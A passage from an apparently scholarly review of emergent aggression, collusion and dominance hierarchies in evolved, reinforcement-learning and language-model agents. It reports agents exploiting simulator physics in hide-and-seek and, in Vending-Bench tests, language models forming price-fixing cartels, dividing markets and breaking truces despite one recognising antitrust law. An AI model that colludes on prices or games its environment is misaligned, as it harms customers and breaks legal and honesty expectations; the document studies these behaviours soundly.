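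The score did not specify the creatures' bodies or tactics, which evolved together. One large creature nudged the cube aside and pinned down its smaller opponent. Another covered the cube to block access. Several two-armed creatures batted the cube sideways with one arm and caught it with the other, and one of them won a playoff between the best creatures from many runs. In some runs, two competing populations alternated in the lead as each evolved counters to the other's tactics.

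Few of the creatures reacted to what their opponents did, although each had sensors for the direction of the cube and of the opponent. A crab-like one walked towards the cube, continued past it and went straight over its rival. The populations adapted to each other over generations, even though most individuals followed a fixed routine. Someone who saw only one bout might think the winner was far more aware of its opponent than it was.

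### What a collection of surprises can establish

Stories like these used to circulate mostly by word of mouth. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected some of them in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They sent a call to mailing lists for researchers in the field, received 90 submissions and chose 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, so most of the stories are first-hand accounts.

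Most of the anecdotes in the collection are not social. For example, when Sims scored creatures on their average speed over ten seconds, some evolved into tall towers that fell over. The collection does not include PolyWorld's cannibals. Besides Ray's parasites and the signalling robots, two anecdotes clearly involve agents affecting one another.

In a 1997 class tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by making a move extremely far away. Opposing programs expanded their stored board to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the match. As with the cube, the designers had made beating an opponent the goal, and only the method was unexpected.

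In a system called Aevol, simulated organisms could release a substance that helped their neighbours. When researchers increased the penalty for making it, most populations soon stopped, but some consistently carried on. Their genes for the substance overlapped with genes they needed to live, so a mutation that ended the cooperation would often have damaged something vital as well.

Lehman and colleagues later gave a more striking account, in which some competing robots lit up after finding food but then drove behind it, hiding the light from the others. They cite a personal communication for this, and the results in the two robot papers don't mention it. The behavior may well have occurred, but this account is weaker evidence than the measurements from 20 runs.

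Even if every anecdote is accurate, the collection can't be used to estimate how often such surprises occur, because nobody counted the experiments that surprised no one. Ninety stories could come from 900 experiments or from 90,000. People with a good story also had more reason to reply, and the editors then picked the best. Lehman and colleagues call surprising outcomes ubiquitous, but their method can't support that claim.

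Journals probably have the opposite bias and contain too few surprises because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers usually fix an odd result and publish only the experiment that worked. The collection reports some of the missing cases but doesn't show how many there are. Lehman and colleagues propose surveying researchers about how often they are surprised. This would at least help estimate how common surprises are, though it would still depend on memory and on what each person counts as a surprise.

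Because Floreano and colleagues reported all 20 runs of each version, we know that unrelated robots selected individually usually evolved to light up away from the food. Their arena had room for only eight of the ten robots at the food, and the frequency of this behavior could change if all ten could fit.

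## Agents trained by reward: aggression, arms races and price collusion

Agents trained by reinforcement learning can learn from a loss such as a missed meal, unlike the robots that misled their rivals, whose behaviour changed only between generations. In the best-known experiments with such agents, those that pursued only their own reward sometimes attacked one another and sometimes learned to hold back.

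### Apples and a beam

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of agents at the AI company DeepMind. In their game Gathering, two agents move around a grid and get 1 point for each apple they collect. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of frames. An agent can also fire a beam in the direction it faces, and a rival hit twice disappears from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses points for a hit, so firing helps the shooter only by leaving it alone with the apples.

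The designers gave the agents a way to attack, much like the shove in the earlier example of berry foragers. Each agent had eight actions: four steps, two turns, standing still and firing. At first it chose at random, so it fired an eighth of the time. By the end of training it still chose at random one time in ten, so random choice would account for firing in only about 1 per cent of its moves.

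Each agent learned separately with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each action and gives later rewards less weight.

After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or when a hit removed the rival for a long time. These differences appeared early in training, and when the firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

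Scarcity makes it useful to remove a rival. If one apple appears every ten frames and two rivals share the apples equally, each collects 2.5 apples in 50 frames. An agent that removes its rival for those 50 frames collects 5, minus any it missed while aiming. If apples appear twice as fast but an agent can't pick more than one every ten frames, it collects 5 whether or not the rival is there, so the beam is useless. Leibo and colleagues found that when apples were abundant enough, even the agents that gave the most weight to later rewards did not learn to attack.

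The agents thus used the beam to get apples, as the argument about power-seeking would suggest, although they learned this by trial and error, without planning. The experiment is good evidence that aggression can arise without a reward for it. But it doesn't show dominance, because the team measured aggression by counting shots and did not record whether one agent in a pair regularly gave way to the other.

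### Why Wolfpack behaved differently

In the team's second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when the partner could share in it from further away. Some wolves learned to meet up before hunting, while others learned to find the prey first and wait for their partner.

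The team also compared two sizes of neural network. The larger network made agents more aggressive in Gathering but less likely to hunt alone in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain both results by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting with a partner is harder than hunting alone, so the larger network helped agents learn the harder behaviour in each game.

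The payoffs alone would not have predicted this effect of network size. To estimate them, the team matched peaceful policies against aggressive ones and recorded the scores. When Gathering was a social dilemma, it was usually a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither attacked. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never had them to itself. Wolfpack also produced Prisoner's Dilemmas, along with other games, but a larger network had the opposite effect there.

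Researchers still use games of this kind. *SocialJax* (2025), for example, is a suite of them for evaluating how groups of agents learn. The games' continued use does not show that the result about scarcity has been replicated.

### Hide-and-seek

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) built rivalry into the rewards of the hide-and-seek game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, whereas Gathering left open whether agents would fight. They gave every hider a reward of 1 when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers got the opposite, so one team's gain was always the other's loss.

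The agents received no direct reward for using tools. Each game took place in a simulated physical world with one to three agents on each side, three to nine boxes, two ramps, and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. A game lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored, so the hiders had time to prepare.

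The two teams went through six stages:

| Stage | What the agents learned | Games played by then |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Hiders flee and seekers pursue them | From early on |
| Fort building | Hiders lock boxes together or against walls and stay inside | About 25 million |
| Ramp use | Seekers move a ramp to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| Ramp defence | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
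| Box surfing | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride it to the fort | About 380 million |
| Surf defence | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later still |

The researchers call this process an autocurriculum, because each team's new strategy creates a new problem for the other team to solve. It resembles the arms races in Ray's soup and in Kumar and colleagues' 2026 Core War experiments, although Ray did not design his programs to compete.

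Baker and colleagues expected ramp defence to be the last stage, so the next two surprised them. Box surfing relied on a quirk of the simulation. An agent moved by applying a force to itself, and it could do this even when it wasn't touching the ground, so if it stood on a box and held on to it, the box moved too. In OpenAI's post about the project, *Emergent tool use*, the team writes that it had not known the environment supported some of the strategies.

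Agents found other exploits, which Packt Hub lists from the team's account. Hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to get ramps out of the play area. Seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launched themselves into the air. When there was no penalty for leaving the area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The version in the paper deducts 10 points from agents that stray too far.

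The sequence depended on more than simple rules and competition. Without walls, agents reached only two or four stages, depending on how much else varied between games. Agents trained with small batches of experience never reached ramp defence. During training, the algorithm used a second network to estimate future rewards. This network received information about the whole world, including what the agents could not see. When the team restricted that information, the agents never got beyond using ramps.

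The term "fort building" may also overstate the agents' understanding. In a separate test, the team rewarded agents for building a shelter around a cylinder. Agents that had already played hide-and-seek learned this slightly more slowly than agents starting from scratch, though both reached the same final score. Hide-and-seek training helped somewhat in three of five such tests. The researchers suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to transfer easily.

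The most striking attack came in a variant of the game in which two seekers earned points by eating 50 food pellets and three hiders lost as many points as the seekers gained. The designers hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, while the seekers were still immobile, two hiders pushed them into a corner and the third fetched a box to trap them. The hiders' designed objective was only to keep the seekers from eating, though an observer might say their goal was to imprison the seekers. Some hostility was to be expected because the teams' rewards were exactly opposed, but the designers had not foreseen that the hiders would restrain their rivals instead of guarding the food.

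### Sellers that learned to keep prices high

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) gave each of two simulated sellers an algorithm whose only objective was its own profit. The sellers set their prices at the same time in each period. They started with no information about the market and couldn't communicate.

Each algorithm used Q-learning, the method underlying Leibo's agents, but with a table in place of a neural network. The table has an entry Q(s, a) for every situation s and price a. Here s is the pair of prices from the previous period. After charging a price, the algorithm updates one entry:

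Q(s, a) becomes (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit the algorithm has just made, and s′ is the new situation. The last term is the value of the best price it could charge next, discounted by δ, normally 0.95. The learning rate α determines how far new experience replaces old. With 15 possible prices, there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries. The algorithm usually charges the price with the highest value, but it also tries random prices at a rate that falls towards zero.

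Two benchmarks help in judging the results. The competitive benchmark is the price at which neither seller could earn more in a single period by changing its own price. The monopoly benchmark is the price that maximises their joint profit. With a unit cost of 1, these are about 1.47 and 1.92. The team measured the *profit gain* as:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is a seller's average profit after training, πᴺ its competitive profit and πᴹ its monopoly profit. The team's demand formula gives about 0.223 for πᴺ and 0.337 for πᴹ, so a seller earning 0.320 has a profit gain of about 85 per cent.

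The average was the same in the case the team studied most closely. Across a wide range of settings for learning and experimentation, average gains were between 70 and 90 per cent. The gain fell to 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four. With two sellers, it was still 71 per cent when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period. The other algorithm responded by cutting its price, and the first made another cut when it regained control. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95 per cent of cases, the forced cut reduced the first algorithm's total discounted profit.

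Suppose both sellers charge 1.78 and earn about 0.323 each. If one cuts its price to 1.62, it earns about 0.355 in that period. In the simulations, its rival would then cut its own price to about 1.54. If both charge about 1.54, each earns about 0.25, so the first period of punishment alone costs the seller more than twice what it gained.

### Collusion or a failure to learn?

Calvano and colleagues follow a common definition in economics, under which collusion requires a scheme of rewards and punishments that makes it worthwhile to keep prices up. High prices alone do not prove collusion, because an algorithm would also charge them by mistake if it had never learned that undercutting is profitable.

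Earlier work gave good reason to suspect such mistakes. In 2008, Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had Q-learning firms choose how much to produce, and the firms restricted output, which raises prices. But firms that had no memory and ignored the future restricted output even more. Such firms can't punish one another or be deterred by punishment, so something other than collusion must have led them to produce less.

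Calvano and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. When their own algorithms had no memory, prices were close to competitive. Lowering δ, which makes the algorithms less patient, also reduced the profit gain, to 16 per cent at a δ of 0.35. Up to 12 of those 16 percentage points could come from rounding the competitive price up to the nearest available one. Below 0.35 the gain rose slightly again, which the theory of collusion doesn't predict. The team suggests that changing δ also affects how quickly the algorithms learn.

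In about half the sessions, each algorithm's final strategy was the best reply to the other's, at least for the prices they actually charged. On average, the algorithms lost only 0.2 per cent by not replying perfectly. After a small price cut by one seller, both sellers charged less than the cut price in the next period, which makes sense as punishment but would be odd if prices were just drifting back to a resting point.

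Together, these checks make it unlikely that the trained algorithms had simply overlooked the profit from undercutting. They provide weaker evidence about real markets. Training typically took from 400,000 to several million periods, during which the algorithms experimented at their owners' expense. Critics also object that a competitor could exploit such algorithms. The team found little opportunity for this after training, but did not establish what a competitor could do before training was complete.

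Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "collusion". *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a broader definition, under which algorithms collude if they produce prices above the competitive level without any human design to collude. Two algorithms that did so only because they failed to learn would count as colluding. That definition may suit a regulator concerned about what customers pay, but it doesn't distinguish such failures from cases where the algorithms learned to deter each other. Researchers still discuss the possibility of error. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), for example, cites *Collusion by mistake*, whose subtitle is a question about whether sophisticated algorithms drive the high profits.

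### Language models as sellers

Language models can keep prices high without long training in a particular market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put such models in a pricing game like Calvano's. They prompted each model to maximise long-term profit but did not suggest colluding, retaliating or avoiding price wars. The models were not told that their competitor was a computer, and could communicate only through the prices they set. They quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. An August 2026 version of the paper reports the same result with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

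Small changes in the wording of the prompts had large effects. One prompt repeated that the seller should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level and led the models to write more about avoiding price wars.

To test whether this written reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced a model's reasoning with a passage from another session that advised against a price war. The model then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the text themselves, but they still don't know what in training makes the models avoid price wars. The training text may well have included that advice in business books, so this experiment is weaker evidence than Calvano's that sellers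 can learn to collude from profit alone. It is more relevant to real commerce, because a firm could start using such a model at once.

Sellers can also collude by dividing a market between them. The language-model firms in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) ended up doing this when they chose how much of several products to supply.

In Vending-Bench Arena, the agreements are explicit. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, has language models run competing vending machines at the same location and lets them email one another. Futurism reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel there. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, the later Opus 4.8 still fixed prices and divided markets, but fixed prices less often than its predecessors. According to the company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, when Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and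 GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

Many of these agreements did not last. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a test with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. Opus 5 had at one point recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law.

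These results come from a company's own tests, with few runs and no experiment that isolates the cause. The models could negotiate in plain English, so we can learn little from their cartels about whether collusion arises without communication. But the broken truces show that one model can both collude and compete in the same market.

### Why self-interest led to both

Leibo's foragers and Calvano's sellers were each rewarded only for their own gains. The foragers learned to attack each other when apples were scarce, while the sellers learned to avoid undercutting each other, at their customers' expense. Rewarding agents separately therefore doesn't lead by default to either competition or cooperation.

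One likely reason is that a forager hit twice is out of the game and cannot respond while the shooter collects apples, whereas a seller that loses customers to a cheaper rival can cut its own price in the next period.

Memory may matter as well. Calvano's sellers knew the previous period's prices, and when they lost that information, most of the extra profit disappeared. Leibo's agents saw only their current surroundings and had no record of who had fired first, so they could hardly have learned to spare only those rivals that had spared them. Leibo and colleagues did not test whether memory would have made their agents more peaceful.

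Giving more weight to later rewards generally made the foragers more aggressive and the sellers less so. In Gathering, an agent spends time aiming and collects the extra apples afterwards, whereas a seller that cuts its price profits immediately and is punished later. To predict whether a selfish, far-sighted agent will attack, we therefore need to know whether the benefits of attacking come before or after the drawbacks.

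## Agents trained by reward: the emergence of a pecking order

In their 2024 experiment, Rachum and colleagues measured whether the same agent keeps giving way, which Leibo's team had not done. They reduced the conflict to a single choice, escalate or yield, and watched whether agents trained only to earn points would form a dominance hierarchy.

### The Chicken Coop

In each episode of their game, Chicken Coop, six agents are split into three random pairs, and each pair plays one round of Chicken. As before, the payoffs are 5 and −2 when only one agent escalates, −10 each when both do, and 0 each when neither does. Before choosing, an agent sees only a number that identifies its opponent, not earlier rounds, other pairs' results or anyone's score.

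Each agent has its own neural network, which the team trained with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. Rank isn't part of the reward, and no agent is stronger than another. Because an episode lasts one round, the algorithm credits a choice only with that round's points, so an agent can't learn to lose points in a fight now to gain deference later. This limit matters for whether the agents can be said to want rank.

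One agent dominates another if its aggressiveness, the share of their meetings in which it escalates, is more than 0.55 higher than the other's. The team called this difference *rapport*, although a high rapport means a very unequal relationship. When one agent nearly always escalates and the other nearly always yields, the rapport is close to 1, so the exact threshold matters little.

### Three hundred populations

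Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations separately. In the sample populations they plotted, every pair of agents formed a dominance relationship, and the agents' overall aggressiveness settled at roughly equal intervals between 0 and 1. A pecking order would produce this spacing, because an agent that dominates three of its five opponents escalates in about three fifths of its meetings, and one that dominates four escalates in about four fifths.

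The 300 populations arrived at 248 different hierarchies, of which only 17 contained cycles. No hierarchy appeared in more than three populations, so at most 51 populations had a cycle and at least 83 per cent formed a line. By the earlier calculation, coin tosses would have produced a line about 2 per cent of the time.

The number of repeats also suggests that the agents' ranks were close to random. If 300 populations each picked one of the 720 possible linear rankings at random, they would be expected to pick about 245 different ones. Almost every population would have a unique hierarchy if they picked from all 32,768 possible outcomes, including nonlinear ones.

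### Why separate games should form a line

A group whose hierarchy contains cycles earns exactly as much as a group with a linear hierarchy, because the two members of a settled pair share 3 points per meeting whichever of them dominates. Something other than the rewards must therefore connect one pair's outcome to another's. Rachum and colleagues don't identify it, but the design of the agents suggests an answer.

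Each agent uses one network for all five opponents, so its starting tendencies towards them are probably related. Suppose A begins by escalating in 52 per cent of its meetings with each opponent, B in 50 per cent and C in 48 per cent. If all three adjust gradually and in the same way, the bolder member of each pair ends up dominant, because both members face the same payoffs. A then dominates B and C, and B dominates C. A cycle could arise only if an agent's tendencies varied enough between opponents to outweigh its general boldness.

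*Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) supports part of this inference. When two simple learners play Chicken, small differences in their initial parameters determine which one learns to yield. With only two players, the experiment can't show whether the same differences would produce a pecking order in a larger group.

Training could strengthen the connection. When A earns 5 points by escalating against B, the algorithm changes weights that A also uses against C, which may make A more likely to escalate against C as well. This would be a winner effect that nobody programmed. An experimenter could test both parts of the explanation by giving each agent a separate, independently initialised network for every opponent. If the explanation is right, the share of linear hierarchies should fall to around 2 per cent.

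A pecking order can form without agents knowing the ranking. *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (Hobson, Mønster and DeDeo, 2018) describes simulated groups of ten animals that knew only their own number of wins and losses and could not tell opponents apart. Most of these groups still developed a basic hierarchy, in which animals directed aggression at lower-ranked opponents without singling out any particular rank. The paper also reports that 77 per cent of 172 real animal groups had patterns of aggression that this rule could have produced. However, the simulations included programmed winner or loser effects, so they show that such effects are enough to produce a hierarchy but not that agents would acquire them.

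### Blurring the opponent's identity

To test whether recognition mattered, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the opponent's number with a random one. They used 11 levels of accuracy, from always correct to always random, and trained ten populations at each level. Rapport was higher when agents identified opponents more accurately. Because the team controlled the accuracy, this is good evidence that recognition helps cause the ranking.

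But dominance relationships as the team defines them could exist without recognition. Suppose two of the six agents always escalate and the other four always yield. An escalating agent averages 2 points per meeting, and would average −0.4 if it switched to yielding. A yielding agent averages −0.8, and would average −1 if it switched to escalating. No agent gains by switching, so the arrangement is stable, and 8 of the 15 pairs have a rapport of 1. Such a group has two classes, with no ranking within either. Recognition allows an agent to yield to some opponents and escalate against others, which a pecking order of six distinct ranks requires.

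### Enforcing the order and passing it on

When a subordinate escalates against a dominant agent, the dominant agent is usually escalating too, and the subordinate gets −10 instead of −2. Rachum and colleagues describe this as punishment, and every agent except the lowest-ranked takes part in it. The dominant agent loses more than the subordinate, since it gets −10 instead of the usual 5, but it keeps escalating.

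Calvano's sellers punished a rival's price cut with cuts of their own. The dominant agent in Chicken Coop cannot be retaliating in this way, because both agents choose at the same moment and neither remembers the last meeting. It would have escalated whatever the other agent did. The penalty works because the dominant agent escalates so predictably. By the earlier calculation, yielding is the better reply to any opponent that escalates in more than 5/13 of meetings.

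The team then tested whether a hierarchy could outlast most of its members. They trained ten populations until each had settled, then replaced some of the agents with untrained ones. Each newcomer took over its predecessor's number, so the experienced agents treated it as they had treated the predecessor. After training the newcomers, the team calculated the percentage of newcomer pairs that had the same dominance relationship as the two agents they had replaced. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median was 80 per cent.

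The count includes only pairs of newcomers. If newcomers learned about each opponent separately, their encounters with experienced agents would not affect how they treated each other, and about 50 per cent of the pairs would match by chance. Most likely, what a newcomer learns from one opponent carries over to others, so a newcomer that always has to yield to experienced agents becomes more likely to yield to other newcomers too. This is the experiment's best evidence for an unprogrammed winner-loser effect.

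A rough calculation fits this explanation. Suppose that the old hierarchy was linear, that the newcomer which dominates more of the experienced agents also comes to dominate the other newcomer, and that a coin toss settles ties. With two experienced agents, half of the newcomer pairs have at least one experienced agent ranked between them. These pairs always match the old order, and the other half match it by chance half the time. On average, 75 per cent of the pairs would match, and the median group would match on five of its six pairs, or 83 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is close to these predictions, though this doesn't prove that the newcomers learned this way.

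Rachum and colleagues suggest that the newcomers could teach a third population, and so on indefinitely, but they did not test this. If each step lost as much of the original order as the first, little of it would remain after a few replacements, though the later groups would probably still have a pecking order.

### The comparison with hens and mice

The team compared their agents with 14 groups of four hens, plotting average aggressiveness by rank for both. The resemblance is less informative than it looks because they included only populations with linear hierarchies, where higher-ranked agents escalate against more opponents. Average aggressiveness is therefore almost guaranteed to fall from the top rank to the bottom. A more interesting similarity is that individual hens and agents both tend to keep their places, whether high or low.

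The comparison with mice covered 20 groups of 12 males and 30 populations of 12 agents. It measured how often a single individual held each rank, rather than several tied in a cycle. In both mice and agents, cycles were least common at the highest and lowest ranks.

Random placement of the cycles could explain that. Suppose a group of 12 contains one cycle of three individuals with adjacent ranks, equally likely to occur anywhere in the ranking. Of the ten places it could occupy, only one includes the top rank, while three include the sixth. Any linear hierarchy with an occasional small cycle would show the same pattern, whatever produced the hierarchy.

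The agents in this comparison also learned 15 times as fast as those in the main experiment, because the team chose the learning rate that made them most similar to the mice. The similarity is therefore partly a result of that choice, as it was when van Haeringen and Hemelrijk tuned DomWorld to match hens. It shows that some version of the model can resemble mice, which is a much weaker result than a correct prediction about mice would have been.

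In preliminary runs with higher learning rates, agents stayed at one rank for a while and then moved to another. Rachum and colleagues liken this to changes of rank in animals, but it could also happen because the training updates were too large for the agents' behavior to settle.

They acknowledge that they used only one learning algorithm and training regime, so other algorithms may not form hierarchies as readily. High rank also has no drawbacks for their agents, while a dominant animal may have to take risks or make sacrifices. The agents have no shared task that their conflicts could disrupt.

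One extension they propose is to use agents that take their rivals' learning into account. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* gives two examples of such agents playing Chicken. In both, one agent mostly escalated and steered the other into yielding almost every time. An agent of this kind comes closer to striving for dominance than any in Chicken Coop, because it adjusts its behaviour according to how that behaviour will affect what its rival learns.

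### SocDom, where strength matters

Olof Leimar's SocDom model, published in 2021, also uses reinforcement learning, but its agents differ in fighting ability, and evolution shapes how they learn. *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (Leimar and Bshary, 2022) added injuries and deaths to the model. Agents in groups of eight fight in pairs during a breeding season. At the end, the program allots some or all of the group's offspring by rank, and the offspring inherit their parents' learning traits with small mutations. The modellers therefore made rank valuable by design, whereas in Chicken Coop it is valuable only because other agents yield.

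The chance that agent i acts aggressively towards agent j depends on a sum:

l = fθᵢ + (1 − f)θᵢⱼ + γξᵢⱼ

Agent i's probability of aggression is 1/(1 + exp(−l)). θᵢ represents what it has learned from fights with any opponent, θᵢⱼ represents what it has learned from fights with j, and ξᵢⱼ is an imperfect impression of their relative strength. The evolved trait f determines how much the agent applies what it learns from one opponent to others. This trait explicitly represents the kind of carry-over that Chicken Coop's shared networks seem to produce.

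Suppose an agent has lost several fights, so that θᵢ is −2, and meets a stranger that looks equally strong, so that the other terms are zero. The probability that the agent is aggressive is 27 per cent if f is 0.5 and 45 per cent if f is 0.1, which is close to the probability for an agent with no history of losing. *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences* describes a later model of this type in which f evolved, in one case, to only about 0.08.

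Leimar and Bshary ran 12 versions of their simulation, which differed in how many offspring depended on rank and how unequally the program divided those offspring. Hierarchies formed in all 12, and most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest. The average correlation between rank and fighting ability was between 0.85 and 0.89 in most versions, and between 0.75 and 0.80 in those where only the top-ranked agent gained from the offspring that depended on rank.

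The loser effect was strongest when the top-ranked agents took most of the contested offspring but every agent could have some offspring without fighting. Under those conditions, weak agents stopped competing early and so avoided injury. Agents in Chicken Coop can't avoid competing because they must play whichever opponent they meet.

When the modellers removed all the penalties for fighting, no hierarchy formed, because no agent submitted. Similarly, if a fight in Chicken brought each agent −1 instead of −10, escalating would be better than yielding against every opponent, and no agent would have a reason to become subordinate. SocDom leaves open what happens when high rank itself carries penalties, because in most versions agents of low or middling rank bore the heaviest ones.

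SocDom's agents can also evolve an inborn reward for acting aggressively, apart from anything they gain by it. Chicken Coop has no such reward, so its aggression is better evidence of what agents can learn from outcomes alone. In *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) found that such biases in how learners value their own actions readily evolve in hawk-dove games.

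### Hierarchies of influence

Other researchers have reported emergent hierarchies that aren't pecking orders. In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three agents to push a box together. They ranked the agents by how strongly each one's actions depended on the positions and movements of the others. Depending on how the networks were initialised, one agent led throughout or the lead changed with the phase of the task. Starting conditions matter here, as they appear to in Chicken Coop, but these agents pursue a joint objective and none gives up a prize to another. The ranking measures influence and provides little evidence of dominance.

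Mao and Tino (2026), in *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, evolved agents without reward training. The agents foraged in groups of three, where one became the "speaker" and the others listened. They recorded who listened to whom and measured how closely the network resembled a set of ordered layers, running each combination of settings 20 times. Stable hierarchies appeared reliably only when mutations in ability were large. When mutations were very small, no lasting order formed, however much the first generation had varied.

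They conclude that the hierarchy arises from variation, competition and reinforcement "rather than explicit design". But their model fixes ability at birth, and its rules make abler agents more likely to become speakers and give them a larger share of the food and an advantage in reproduction.

The rule for choosing a speaker may explain much of the effect of mutation. An agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to exp(βα), where α is its ability and β sets how much ability counts. If β is 1, an agent that is 0.1 points abler than two equally able companions speaks 36 per cent of the time, slightly more than the one-in-three chance it would have if all three were equal. With a lead of 2 points, it speaks 79 per cent of the time. The role of speaker therefore passes around almost at random when mutations are small and agents stay nearly equal, but large mutations create differences in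 ability that the rule turns into a ranking. Choosing speakers at random and letting listeners learn whom to follow could show how much hierarchy the agents' interactions add.

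## Language-model agents in controlled experiments: deference, survival and rivalry

Language models have been trained on text about army ranks, office politics, shipwrecks and price wars before an experiment begins, whereas the agents in Chicken Coop started with nearly random policies and no exposure to hierarchies. As with the castaways and their coconuts, a behaviour that appears nowhere in the code may come from this training text, and a few words in the prompt may be enough to bring it out.

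Behaviour copied from human writing can do as much harm as behaviour an agent works out for itself, but it needs a different explanation. Leibo's foragers learned to fire their beam because firing brought them more apples. If a language model attacks on its first turn, before it has gained or lost anything, its experience in the simulation can't explain the attack. The model must have inferred from the prompt that attacking would benefit it, or followed a pattern from its training, or both. Experimenters can rarely change a model's training, but they can change the prompt and see whether the behaviour changes.

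### Senior experts and junior trainees

In 1972 the sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues paired enlisted members of the Air Force and led each to believe that the partner held a different rank. The participants judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white, saw each other's answers and could then change their own. Those who thought their partner outranked them deferred more often.

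In *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, Barkett (2026) adapted this experiment for pairs of language models. Each model rated how positive a film review was, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then read a description of its partner, saw both ratings and gave a final rating. Barkett counted a model as deferring if its final rating moved towards its partner's first rating by more than 0.01. Each condition had about 500 pairs. In identical pairs both models were GPT-4.1 nano, and in mixed pairs the second was the older GPT-3.5 Turbo.

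| Pair | Labels | First model defers | Second model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | First senior, second junior | 24% | 59% |
| Identical | Equal | 43% | 44% |
| Mixed | First senior, second junior | 37% | 78% |
| Mixed | First junior, second senior | 77% | 74% |
| Mixed | Equal | 76% | 78% |
| Mixed | None | 76% | 75% |

The labels had a large effect on identical models, but they were close to orders. The prompts called one model a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", and stated whose judgement took precedence. In a pilot study where the prompts described only credentials and expertise, the gap between the two models was 6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. With the new wording, it was 35 points. Barkett concludes that the models respond mainly to explicit instructions about authority and much less to the social cues from which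 people infer rank.

The experiment measures deference but doesn't test whether a model would seek seniority. Each pair met once, and neither model could do anything to change its label. The deference also differs from status as defined earlier, which rests on voluntary respect, because the prompt specified how much weight the junior model should give its partner.

Barkett also concludes that capability matters more than status, because calling the weaker model senior didn't make the stronger one defer meaningfully more than its partner. The figures for mixed pairs don't support this very well. With equal labels, the two models deferred about equally often, although one was more capable. GPT-4.1 nano deferred in 76 per cent of trials with the weaker partner but in only 43 per cent with a copy of itself, the opposite of what respect for ability would produce. The models also had little chance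 to judge each other's ability, because the introductions didn't name the model versions and the only real evidence either had about its partner was a single number.

A simpler explanation is that two copies of one model often give the same first rating. A model can't move towards a partner that already agrees with it, so same-model pairs would show less deference regardless of how the models assessed each other. Counting only the pairs whose first ratings differed would test this. The reversal may have failed simply because the labels had little influence on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which deferred in 74 to 78 per cent of trials under every label.

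### Authority without labels

Labels can create deference by instruction, so a harder test is whether some agents gain influence when none of them has a rank. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated a village of 18 agents over 30 rounds. Twelve agents belonged to two families of six, and the other six had no relatives. In each round, the agents made speeches and proposed how they and others should divide their working time among three goods. Each agent then decided alone how to divide its own time. The village had no leader, vote or means of enforcement.

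The researchers measured an agent's authority by how closely other agents' final decisions matched its proposals for them. Authority remained unequal throughout. The agents that made the most proposals had the most authority, while wealth and the complexity of an agent's speeches had no clear independent effect.

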